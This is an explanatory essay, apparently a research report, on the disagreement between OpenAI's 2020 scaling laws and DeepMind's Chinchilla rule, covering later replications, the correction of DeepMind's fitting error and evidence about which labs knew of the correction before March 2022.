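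C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²,  so  N = √(C/120)

For GPT-3's budget of 3.14 × 10²³ operations, this rule gives 51 billion parameters and 1.02 trillion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than three times as many, and was trained on 300 billion tokens, less than a third as many. OpenAI had only about 500 billion tokens of text at the time, so to follow the rule it would have had to collect more or train the model on the same text twice.

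### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind ran a full-scale test against Gopher, its 2021 model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, the three methods gave an optimal size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of that range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
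|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (high-school reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

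Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its overall score beat the 63.4% that professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter of Gopher's memory and computation to run.

The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher wasn't perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used 17% more compute by the 6 × N × D estimate, although DeepMind counted the budgets as equal. DeepMind had also switched to a better optimiser, stored the parameters more precisely during training, and slightly changed the mix of text. Its tests on a model with 680 million parameters showed that the optimiser and the extra precision helped. Chinchilla also trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test material.

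These differences could explain a small gain, but probably not 10 points on BIG-bench and reading comprehension from a model a quarter of the size. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that Gopher and Chinchilla were their only comparable runs at that scale. The test therefore shows that 20 training tokens per parameter work better than about 1, but not whether 20 work better than 10 or 40.

### DeepMind's explanation

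Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement mainly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. A training program usually raises the learning rate from zero during a short warm-up, then lowers it along a cosine curve. The small steps at the end let the parameters settle, which lowers the loss.

OpenAI had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, one that ran for about 130 billion tokens. At 10 billion tokens, training on that schedule is still changing the model in large steps, so the loss is higher than it would have been under a schedule that ended there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that OpenAI had therefore underestimated how well models perform after short training runs, and that this contributed to its conclusion that models should grow faster than data.

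DeepMind's researchers had good evidence for the first part of this argument. In their experiments, a schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly raised the loss. They did not test whether it also changed the best way to divide compute, and it might not, because a bad schedule might hurt large and small models about equally. They also pointed out that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million, so the bend in the power law could have misled OpenAI.

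The schedule explanation became the standard one. A textbook-style survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still says that OpenAI went wrong by extrapolating from early stages of training rather than from runs "trained to convergence". But DeepMind's models hadn't converged either, and both groups agreed that training to the lowest possible loss wastes compute.

### What later experiments found

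Two groups investigated the disagreement independently in June 2024. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's result, then corrected one thing at a time until they reached DeepMind's. They did more than 900 training runs with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text.

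They started from 0.88, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues first measured for model size. OpenAI's paper gives more prominence to 0.73, the value Kaplan and colleagues got after correcting for their inefficient batches.

| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's choices | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
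| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI had left this layer out of its compute estimates, perhaps because the layer shared its parameters with the embeddings, which OpenAI had also left out. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but in Porian's experiments the layer accounted for about 10% of the compute for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest.

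OpenAI's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. For small models, that was longer than the best training run. They had to keep training just to finish the warm-up, which made the best amount of data look too large at small compute budgets. That amount then seemed to rise only slowly as the budget grew, so it seemed best to use nearly all the extra compute for making the model larger. Porian and colleagues fixed this by making the warm-up proportional to model size.

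Batch size caused a similar problem. At half a million tokens per batch, the smallest models trained for only a few hundred steps, which was probably too few. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size and learning rate for each model size, and adjusted another optimiser setting that matters when batches are small.

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, although DeepMind had given the mismatch as its main explanation for the disagreement. The final setup used no decay and still reproduced the Chinchilla rule, predicting a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's for the same compute. Decay improves the model, and the improvement grows with scale, but it barely affects the best balance between model size and data.

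Porian and colleagues also kept their tuned settings and restored only the uncounted layer and the long warm-up. The exponent rose to 0.72, close to the 0.73 in the Kaplan rule. This is their most useful result for judging the published rule, because OpenAI had already tried to correct for batch size. With that correction in place, the uncounted layer and the warm-up can explain nearly all of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50.

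Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached part of this answer almost entirely by calculation. They asked what DeepMind would have found if it had measured model size as OpenAI did, excluding embeddings, and had looked only at small models.

The embedding table has a row for each token in the vocabulary, so its size grows in proportion to the network's width. If a network keeps the same shape, the rest of its parameters grow as the cube of the width. Embeddings therefore grow only as the cube root of everything else. Pearce and Song fitted the relation

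N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

to the models in DeepMind's paper, with N as the count without embeddings. A network with a million other parameters has 4.7 million in its embeddings. With a billion others it has 47 million, less than 5% of the total.

In a very small network, almost all the parameters are embeddings, so the total grows roughly as N^(1/3). The model term in DeepMind's formula, A/N_total^α, then falls only as N^(−α/3). Replacing α with α/3 in the allocation rule gives an exponent of β/(α/3 + β). With the best available constants, that is 0.76, compared with 0.51 for a very large network. Anyone who measured small networks this way would conclude that models should grow much faster than data.

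Pearce and Song then simulated training curves for 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes. They found an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used for DeepMind's formula. They also trained five real models, none with more than 5 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from an OpenAI-style schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation predicts a decrease.

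Pearce and Song missed the warm-up problem, and the models they trained were so small that their results probably exaggerate the effect of embeddings. Porian's evidence is stronger because it comes from real training at about OpenAI's scale. But in both studies, the largest cause of the disagreement was the parameters that OpenAI had left out to make its plot tidier.

The same errors at least partly explain why OpenAI found nearly the same exponent for images, video and mathematics in October 2020. According to Porian and colleagues, Henighan's group also left out the last layer and used a long warm-up.

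Pearce and Song also compared how fast loss falls with compute. OpenAI's exponent was −0.057 before the batch correction, while DeepMind's formula implies one between −0.155 and −0.178. Most of the difference arises because DeepMind's formula includes a floor, E, below which loss cannot fall, and OpenAI's does not. OpenAI's exponent therefore describes the whole loss, while DeepMind's describes only the part above E. When Pearce and Song fitted OpenAI's formula to simulated DeepMind data, again using small models and not counting embedding parameters, they got an exponent of about −0.07.

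### The mistake in DeepMind's formula

DeepMind's fitted formula had recommended far more data than its other methods did. In April 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, traced the reason in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they read the position and colour of each point from the image file of one of DeepMind's plots. This gave them the model size, compute and loss of 245 training runs. They left out five unusual runs and fitted the formula to the rest.

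| | DeepMind's fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Best split of GPT-3's compute | 31 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens | 53 billion parameters, 0.99 trillion tokens |

DeepMind's apparent precision was one clue that something was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would need about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had made a few hundred.

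One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the problem arose because the fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the quantity it was minimising so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. It also stopped early each time the group refitted the data to estimate the uncertainty, so the estimates hardly changed and looked very precise. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper added a further error, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

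The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's compute. The corrected one implies about 20, in line with the best-loss and equal-compute methods and with the ratio DeepMind used. The correction therefore strengthened the Chinchilla rule, but it also showed how uncertain the rule is for larger models. At 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, the corrected fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

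The mistake affected other people's work. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a web article on the replication, lists several projects that relied on the incorrect constants. One group used them to balance the cost of training a model against the cost of running it, and another used them to estimate the carbon emissions from training a model to a given loss.

### Is it really 20 tokens per parameter?

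Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts printed in DeepMind's paper differ from those the standard formula gives for the network dimensions printed beside them. The counts differ for all 50 models, by as much as 15.2%. But the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stays near 20 whichever counts are used.

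They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see what would break the rule. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters made the ratio drift as compute grew, because a fixed number is a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. Leaving out embeddings has a similar effect, which supports Pearce and Song's explanation of OpenAI's error.

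In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the equal-compute method, which has become the most popular of the three. The valleys it produces are not true parabolas. If α and β differ, one side is steeper, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola falls slightly to one side of the real minimum. With DeepMind's published exponents and a wide range of model sizes, the estimate of the best model size is off by about 4%, even with perfect data.

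Real experiments can do worse, especially if the model sizes are not centred on the minimum. When Czech and colleagues applied the method to data from Meta's Llama 3, it gave a token count about 60% higher than the fitted formula did. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, this would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. They recommend returning to the fitted formula, with a more reliable fitting program. So the method DeepMind got wrong in 2022 may be the best of the three when done properly.

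The formula has limits too, because it simply adds a model term to a data term. This assumes that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta with hundreds of training runs and found that it is not quite true, since increasing both together helps more than the sum predicts. Their alternative raises the sum to a power k:

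L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is DeepMind's formula. Any other value makes the benefit of data depend on model size, as in OpenAI's 2020 formula. On Meta's own runs, the new formula cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI may therefore have been right to link model size and data, even though its exponents were wrong.

DeepMind's formula still predicted better than OpenAI's original one in a later test. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both formulas to runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. OpenAI's formula explained 50% of the variation on average, and DeepMind's explained 78%.

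Raising a sum to a positive power doesn't change where its minimum falls, so Videau's formula leads to an allocation rule of the same form as DeepMind's. But the fitted constants differ, and the gap between the recommended ratios of tokens to parameters grows with compute, reaching a factor of 100 at the largest current budgets. Videau and colleagues report that their formula fits the measured ratios more closely. The evidence for a ratio near 20 is good up to about Chinchilla's scale. Far beyond that, the recommended ratio depends heavily on which formula a laboratory chooses.

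Part of the trouble is that small choices matter a lot and papers often don't report them. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, describes how hard it was to reproduce earlier results.

### Did a bug mislead the industry for two years?

In July 2026, an article that spread on Chinese social media claimed that a bug in OpenAI's 2020 paper had misled the whole industry for two years and wasted a trillion dollars of compute. An online rebuttal, *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, traces the word "bug" to a blog post by Diogo Almeida, who had worked on training language models at OpenAI. Almeida admitted that he had missed the problem too, and asked only for a correction to the original paper.

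"Bug" is a fair word for some of what went wrong. Leaving out as much as 90% of a small model's compute is an accounting error, and a warm-up longer than the best training run is a flaw in the experiment. But other researchers could find both problems without seeing OpenAI's code, because the paper described how it counted parameters and how long the warm-up lasted.

The rebuttal that any team would have got the same biased curve in 2020 also goes too far. Porian and colleagues point out that the warm-up problem is visible in OpenAI's own plots, where the best number of steps is often near or below 3,000. Komatsuzaki had also recommended equal growth in 2019, with far fewer resources than OpenAI.

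Hoffmann and colleagues list five of the largest language models of the time, with 137 to 530 billion parameters. None had trained on more than 300 billion tokens. The Kaplan rule encouraged this but doesn't fully explain it. GPT-3 was much smaller than the measured rule recommended for its compute. The rule also called for more text for larger models, but these models all trained on about as much text as GPT-3 or less.

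The corrected DeepMind formula gives a rough estimate of the compute wasted on oversized models. It puts GPT-3's loss at 0.191 above the floor, and the best possible loss for the same compute at 0.175 above it. Since that part of the loss falls as C^−0.178, a better-balanced model could have matched GPT-3 with about 61% of the compute. Better-balanced models could also have matched Gopher with about half its compute, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, with about a third. These figures are approximate because the formula is least reliable for models trained on so little data for their size. They also leave out the higher cost of running oversized models after training.

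So a large share of the training compute did go to waste, as Pearce and Song also concluded. But a trillion dollars is an absurdly high figure. At the price Czech and colleagues use for modern chips, the compute wasted in training GPT-3 would cost about $70,000. Even if each operation had cost a hundred times as much on 2020 chips, the total would be $7 million.

The viral article also claimed that a French model can learn grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than an English one. According to the rebuttal, this figure came from a reader's comment under a blog post, and the only peer-reviewed comparison found that French was less efficient. The article's "two years" is about right if it means the time between OpenAI's paper in January 2020 and DeepMind's in March 2022. Whether the whole industry was mistaken for that long depends on what other laboratories had worked out in private.

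## Which labs knew of the correction before DeepMind published it?

DeepMind is the only laboratory known to have had the Chinchilla rule before March 2022. It had probably known the rule for some months by then, less than the year or more that a well-known rumour implies. In September 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly described a plan that fits the rule, though he may have had other reasons for it. The main evidence about Anthropic and Google is the size of their models, which is easy to misread.

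### Gopher's missing year

The rumour comes from Ethan Caballero, then a master's student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. In a 2022 interview with The Inside View, *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, he said that DeepMind's papers on Gopher and Chinchilla were "a year old" when they came out, because the models had finished training a year earlier. Caballero didn't work at DeepMind and gave no source, so his claim is second-hand. He said he didn't know why the delay was so long.

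He was right about Gopher. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) reported in *Scaling Language Models* that they trained it for 920 hours, or about 38 days, in November and December 2020. Its model card, a standard form describing a model and its uses, also dates the model to December 2020. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) announced the model publicly a year later in *Language modelling at scale*, on 8 December 2021.

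DeepMind spent at least part of that year testing Gopher. Rae and colleagues evaluated it and its smaller versions on 152 tasks, and studied bias, toxic language and conversation. In one published conversation, a researcher asks Gopher who won the women's US Open in 2021. Emma Raducanu won it that September, so the group was still experimenting with the model nine months after training it.

*Is the scaling race finally on*, a LessWrong post written after Chinchilla, gives a less charitable reading. It says DeepMind "secretly replicated/surpassed GPT-3" in 2020 and published only after several others had done the same. Both readings could be true, since a lab that wants to keep quiet has no reason to hurry its tests.

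### When did DeepMind train Chinchilla?

The year-long delay is much harder to believe for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues give no training dates, but their model card is dated March 2022, the month the paper appeared. On Gopher's card, DeepMind entered the month training ended, a year before Gopher's paper was published. If it filled in both cards the same way, Chinchilla finished training only weeks before its paper came out. But someone may have copied the paper's date onto the card.

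The order of events is stronger evidence. If Chinchilla was a year old in March 2022, DeepMind had finished it by about March 2021, three months after Gopher. In those three months, the group would have had to train most of the 400 or so models behind the rule, fit the curves, choose a size and train Chinchilla. It would also have needed to discover that Gopher's way of storing parameters during training had damaged the model. Rae and colleagues describe that discovery as the result of later analysis, and Hoffmann and colleagues used the improved method for Chinchilla.

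Training Chinchilla alone would have taken about half that time. Its compute budget was slightly larger than Gopher's, and on Gopher's 4,096 chips, at the same speed, the training would have taken about 45 days. The schedule isn't impossible, but Caballero had probably heard a true story about Gopher and applied it to both models.

The same arithmetic gives a rough latest date for DeepMind's first use of the rule, which was to choose Chinchilla's size. If training took six weeks and testing and writing took a few more, DeepMind chose the size by about January 2022, or somewhat later if it used more or faster chips. DeepMind therefore probably knew of the correction for at least two months, but less than a year, before publishing it. Three to six months seems most likely, because the group tested Chinchilla on about 150 tasks before publishing. The internal record of when the training job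 started would settle the question.

### What DeepMind left out in December 2021

Twenty of the 22 people who wrote the Chinchilla paper also co-wrote the Gopher paper, which came out less than four months earlier. They had very likely begun the experiments behind the new rule by the time the Gopher paper was published.

Rae and colleagues included a long appendix on making models cheaper to train and run. They had tried removing unimportant parameters, training a small model to imitate a large one, and starting a large model from the parameters of a smaller one. They called none of these methods "remarkably successful". For future work they suggested other network designs, less precise arithmetic, and models that look up text as they go, but not training a smaller model on more text.

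DeepMind trained Gopher on only an eighth of the roughly 2.35 trillion tokens it had collected. It trained the five smaller models in the family, which went down to 44 million parameters, on the same amount. Readers could therefore see from the results how much increasing model size helped, but not how much adding text would have helped.

The one clue was a model that DeepMind published in the same month. It had about 7 billion parameters and searched a large store of text while making its predictions. According to Rae and colleagues, it performed about as well as GPT-3 but used less than a tenth of the training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues later wrote that looking up text in this way is like training on about ten times as much, which suggested that the amount of data mattered more than people had thought.

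Some of the work DeepMind published in early 2022 did not reflect the correction. Aidan Clark, who also worked on Chinchilla, led a scaling study of networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. His team trained every model on the same number of tokens, as OpenAI had in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that this might have made such networks look less useful than they are. Clark's team may have designed its experiments before anyone at DeepMind knew of the correction.

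DeepMind's researchers published a very long paper on a large language model, including a discussion of training costs, when they probably already suspected that the model was the wrong size. So if a paper from OpenAI or Google doesn't mention the problem, we can't conclude much about whether its authors knew of it.

### Altman's question session

The best-known evidence about OpenAI comes from an online meeting in September 2021, where Altman answered questions from about 250 people, most of them from LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI and its risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, a news article based on one attendee's notes, he said GPT-4 probably wouldn't be much larger than GPT-3 but would need far more computing power. He also said many people would be surprised by how much AI could improve without more parameters.

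This went against the rumours of the time. The head of the chip company Cerebras had told WIRED that he understood from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. Altman told the meeting that OpenAI wasn't aiming for that.

His reported plan doesn't fit the Kaplan rule either. If the parameter count stays the same, extra training compute has to go into more tokens. A model of GPT-3's size with ten times GPT-3's compute would train on 3 trillion tokens, or 17 per parameter, close to the Chinchilla rule's 20. Under the Kaplan rule, OpenAI would instead have made the model 5.4 times larger.

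Caballero made this connection after DeepMind's paper came out. He told The Inside View that someone on the chat server of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models, had pointed out that Altman "already said this like six months ago". Caballero agreed that using much more compute without a larger model means training on more data.

But no recording of the meeting exists, and the notes are no longer public. The note-taker, who writes as p.b., explained why in *Sam Altman Q and A notes aftermath*. Altman had spoken on the understanding that nobody would record the meeting. LessWrong's moderators took the notes down while they asked what he wanted, and he replied that he liked to be able to talk to the community in an "off the record-ish way". So he had the notes removed for privacy, not because he said they were wrong.

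Some attendees said the notes were wrong. One complained that they turned hesitant answers into flat claims and got a few things completely wrong, and p.b. corrected some of these errors. The specific complaints that survive are about the Turing test, the arrival of human-level AI and the merging of people with machines, and none is about GPT-4's size or compute. Other attendees also remembered Altman saying that the model would be about the same size, so he probably said something close to what The Decoder reported.

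It is less clear what Altman meant by it. In a later online argument, one person wrote that OpenAI was simply going to train a GPT-3-like model for much longer, but when asked, could no longer remember whether Altman had said this or whether it was an inference from what he said. Another attendee remembered Altman talking about models that would think for longer about hard questions, which would use more compute after training. The Decoder's article names better data, better algorithms and more careful fine-tuning as the main sources of progress, and doesn't mention longer training.

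OpenAI also had a practical reason to keep GPT-4 small, since it would have to pay to run the model every time a customer used it. The remarks therefore suggest that OpenAI had stopped following the Kaplan rule by September 2021, but they don't show that it had measured a better one.

The LessWrong post on the scaling race goes further, calling it "very likely" that OpenAI had at least noticed a problem caused by AdamW, a newer optimiser that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that a model trained with AdamW overtakes one trained with the older Adam optimiser only about 80% of the way through training, so short or unfinished runs could be misleading. The post's claim was a guess, and later experiments traced most of OpenAI's error instead to uncounted compute and a long warm-up.

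### OpenAI's technical papers

In early March 2022, three weeks before DeepMind's paper, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI, led by Greg Yang of Microsoft, published a way to choose training settings for a large model by tuning a small one. Normally the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider. Yang's group changed how the network's starting values and learning rates depend on its width, so that the best settings stayed nearly the same. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. This model beat the original GPT-3 of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run.

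OpenAI's researchers therefore knew by then that GPT-3's settings had been far from ideal. That was a good reason to distrust scaling curves from the same period, because badly chosen settings can hurt small and large models by different amounts. But the paper is about how to train a model of a given size and doesn't address the allocation rule, which determines how large the model should be. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise cited it as a method for choosing the learning rate and batch size.

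OpenAI's GPT-4 report, from March 2023, looks more promising. The company predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, the largest of which used a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted a curve of the form

L(C) = a × C^b + c

where c is the floor. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run itself.

A laboratory can make such a forecast without knowing the best split between parameters and data, as long as it trains its small models in the same way as the large one. If OpenAI had given every model 2 tokens per parameter, or 200, it could still have fitted a smooth curve and predicted the next point on it. The dates don't show whether OpenAI knew of the correction before DeepMind published it either, because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, five months after publication, and OpenAI disclosed neither the model's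 size nor its number of training tokens.

The most useful document would be a plan for GPT-4 from before March 2022 that gave both numbers. The settings for GPT-3.5 would also help, since OpenAI says it trained that model around early 2022 as a test of its new system.

### Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model

Anthropic may have known of the correction before DeepMind published it, because several of its founders had co-written OpenAI's scaling laws paper. Kaplan and some of his colleagues had also publicly doubted their rule in October 2020, more than a year before DeepMind corrected it.

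In December 2021, Anthropic described a family of language models in a paper on building a helpful assistant. The largest had 52 billion parameters and trained on about 400 billion tokens, or 7.7 per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher had trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. The table compares Anthropic's model with others from the same period and shows the model size each rule gives for the same compute. The Kaplan sizes use OpenAI's measured constants without a correction for batch size.

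| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Size under the Kaplan rule | Size under the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 1.1 | 730 billion | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 0.5 | 1,080 billion | 85 billion |
| Anthropic's largest model | 52 billion | 7.7 | 260 billion | 32 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 20 billion | 23 | 150 billion | 22 billion |
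| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 1.4 | 2,400 billion | 145 billion |

Anthropic's model is a fifth of the size given by the measured Kaplan rule, and only 1.6 times the size given by the Chinchilla rule. This is weak evidence that the founders had already corrected their mistake, because every model in the table is well below its Kaplan size, including Gopher, which DeepMind trained before it had a better rule.

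OpenAI's other method from 2020, the formula for model size and training steps, comes much closer to Anthropic's 52 billion parameters. With GPT-3's batch size, it gives about 70 billion for Anthropic's compute, and the difference between the two sizes has little effect on the loss. So Anthropic's founders could have chosen this size with their own published formula. They may also have wanted a model that was cheap to run, since they planned to collect many human judgements of its answers.

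Caballero told The Inside View that he had asked Kaplan how much text the best-equipped organisation could collect, and remembered estimates from 500 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Someone who expected to need only slightly more text than GPT-3 used would have little reason to worry about that. But Caballero didn't say when they talked, and it may have been after DeepMind's paper came out. He also said he didn't know whether Anthropic delayed its papers.

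The evidence that Anthropic knew of the correction early is therefore weaker than the evidence that OpenAI did. Anthropic could have chosen its model's size with or without knowing of the correction. The scaling curves it used to choose 52 billion parameters in 2021 would show whether it knew.

### Google and PaLM

Google's research division was best placed to learn of the correction early, since DeepMind belonged to the same parent company. Yet in early April 2022, about a week after DeepMind's paper, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would have gone to a model about a quarter of that size, trained on nearly four times as much text.

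PaLM took about 64 days to train, so Google must have fixed its size by the start of February. Google's researchers clearly hadn't applied the Chinchilla rule when they made that choice. They may never have heard of it, or may have heard too late to change a run already using thousands of chips.

Google's PaLM team knew of the correction by the time they published. They compared PaLM with Chinchilla on a set of BIG-bench tasks and discussed, without settling, whether a smaller model trained on more text might do as well. A team could add this to a paper in a week, but an early copy of DeepMind's results would have made it easier. This suggests that Google learned of the correction slightly before the public did. Dated drafts of the PaLM paper, or the email in which DeepMind first shared its results, would show how much earlier.

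Caballero also claimed, citing people he wouldn't name, that Google had language models "way bigger than GPT-3" that it didn't put in papers. This may well be true, and PaLM fitted the description until April 2022, when Google published it. But such models would be evidence against early knowledge of the correction, because a lab that knew its models were too large would have had little reason to keep building bigger ones.

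According to Caballero, Kaplan had given him a possible reason why Google might be slow to act on such results. Kaplan told him that Google had 10 or even 100 times as much compute as OpenAI or Anthropic, but divided it among many teams instead of using most of it for one training run. A team with a small share of the compute has less to lose from a bad allocation rule than a company spending most of its budget on one model.

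Microsoft's record also suggests that OpenAI didn't know by 2021 that large language models needed far more text. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, and its researchers worked with OpenAI on the tuning method. But Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG on only 270 billion tokens, the lowest ratio of tokens to parameters in the table. If OpenAI did know, it either didn't tell Microsoft or told the wrong people there.

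### What outsiders could see

Someone outside the large laboratories could have suspected the problem before March 2022, because under Komatsuzaki's 2019 rule of thumb, GPT-3 had been trained on too little text. Caballero remembered Komatsuzaki telling him in 2019 that scaling was "gonna take over everything", and said their conversations were part of why he came to take OpenAI's scaling laws seriously.

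Another hint was that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on fewer tokens than it had collected, according to the model's published details. In the arguments over Altman's remarks, at least one person predicted from this that GPT-4 would train for much longer, and added that other enormous models had performed worse than expected.

EleutherAI came closest to following the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it. GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI released in February 2022, a month before DeepMind's paper, had trained on about 470 billion tokens. That is 23 per parameter, close to the ratio DeepMind recommended. The match was probably luck. For the same compute, the Kaplan rule recommended a 150-billion-parameter model, which EleutherAI couldn't have trained because it relied on donated computing and would have needed far more hardware to fit the model in memory.

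## What did other labs do differently after each paper?

EleutherAI picked a model small enough for the hardware it could borrow, so the model's size is weak evidence of what EleutherAI knew. Richer laboratories could choose more freely, so their models are better evidence of what each paper changed. There is no sign that Baidu's paper led another company to build a large model, although its authors took jobs at many of the companies that later did. After OpenAI's paper, laboratories expected larger models to be worth building, but they copied GPT-3 and mostly ignored the Kaplan rule. Within about a year, DeepMind's paper had changed how much text laboratories trained on, and many of them then used far more than it recommended.

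### Baidu's authors change jobs

Other researchers mostly treated the Baidu paper as background. In February 2021, Hutter, who worked at DeepMind, began a theoretical paper by mentioning the recent scaling-law papers, "most notably by OpenAI". When Rae and colleagues introduced Gopher that December, they credited two groups with finding power laws for language models, one with recurrent networks and the other, Kaplan's, with transformers. The first group was presumably Baidu's, but the citation has a question mark where the names should be. Rae and colleagues were generous to OpenAI in writing that the groups had worked "independently", since Kaplan's group cited Baidu's papers and Amodei had worked at Baidu.

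Viering and Loog had doubts about the evidence because Baidu's team had to tune its networks heavily at every data size before the power law appeared. They considered a power law only "a good candidate" for the learning curves of deep networks. This is a fair statistical objection, but it would matter less to a company planning a large model, which would tune its networks anyway.

Andrew Ng, who had led Baidu's AI work, called the result "a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws" in a late 2024 letter titled *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*. He traced his own belief in scale to a diagram he presented in 2010, which Adam Coates and Honglak Lee had made in his Stanford group. It showed a range of models all doing better as they grew. Ng says the diagram was the main reason he pushed to start Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, with scaling up as its first goal. So belief in scale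 had already changed a major decision at Google years before anyone at Baidu fitted a scaling curve.

The Baidu researchers spread more widely through the field than citations of their paper did. Of the nine people on Hestness's team, at least seven later built large models or the tools for them, or studied how other systems scale.

| Baidu author | Later employer | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Heewoo Jun | OpenAI | Scaling laws for images, video and mathematics |
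| Sharan Narang | Google, then Meta | T5, PaLM, Llama 2 |
| Yanqi Zhou | Google | T5 |
| Mostofa Patwary | Nvidia | Megatron-LM, Megatron-Turing NLG |
| Joel Hestness | Cerebras | Cerebras-GPT |
| Newsha Ardalani | Meta | Scaling laws for recommendation systems |
| Greg Diamos | His own company | Software for running language models |

Jun is the most direct link to OpenAI. ML Anthology, an index of research papers, lists two 2020 papers that Jun published with OpenAI's Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Jun also co-wrote the October 2020 paper by Henighan and colleagues that extended the scaling laws beyond language. But Jun's name isn't on the January 2020 paper, and OpenAI could have learned of Baidu's curves without Jun, because Baidu had published them and Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu before joining OpenAI in 2016.

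Narang and Zhou both worked on T5, which Google published in October 2019. The T5 team asked what a researcher should do with four times as much compute, which is the question an allocation rule answers. They tried training for longer, using a larger model, and doing some of each. All of these helped, but the team didn't fit a formula. In 2022, Narang and other Google researchers compared ten kinds of network and found that the best design at one size isn't always the best at another. That undercuts the claim in Narang's Baidu paper that rival designs improve at the same rate.

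Patwary's career fits the Baidu results least well. Baidu had found that data should grow faster than the model, but Patwary helped lead the work on Megatron-Turing NLG, which was trained on only half a token of text per parameter. His more lasting contribution was probably to Megatron-LM, free Nvidia software for splitting a large model across many processors. Meta, AI21 Labs and EleutherAI used it. Diamos also moved into this kind of work, and told an interviewer in Connected Social Media's *Greg Diamos AI ML software pioneer* that he builds the software that applications like ChatGPT need to run.

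### Copying GPT-3

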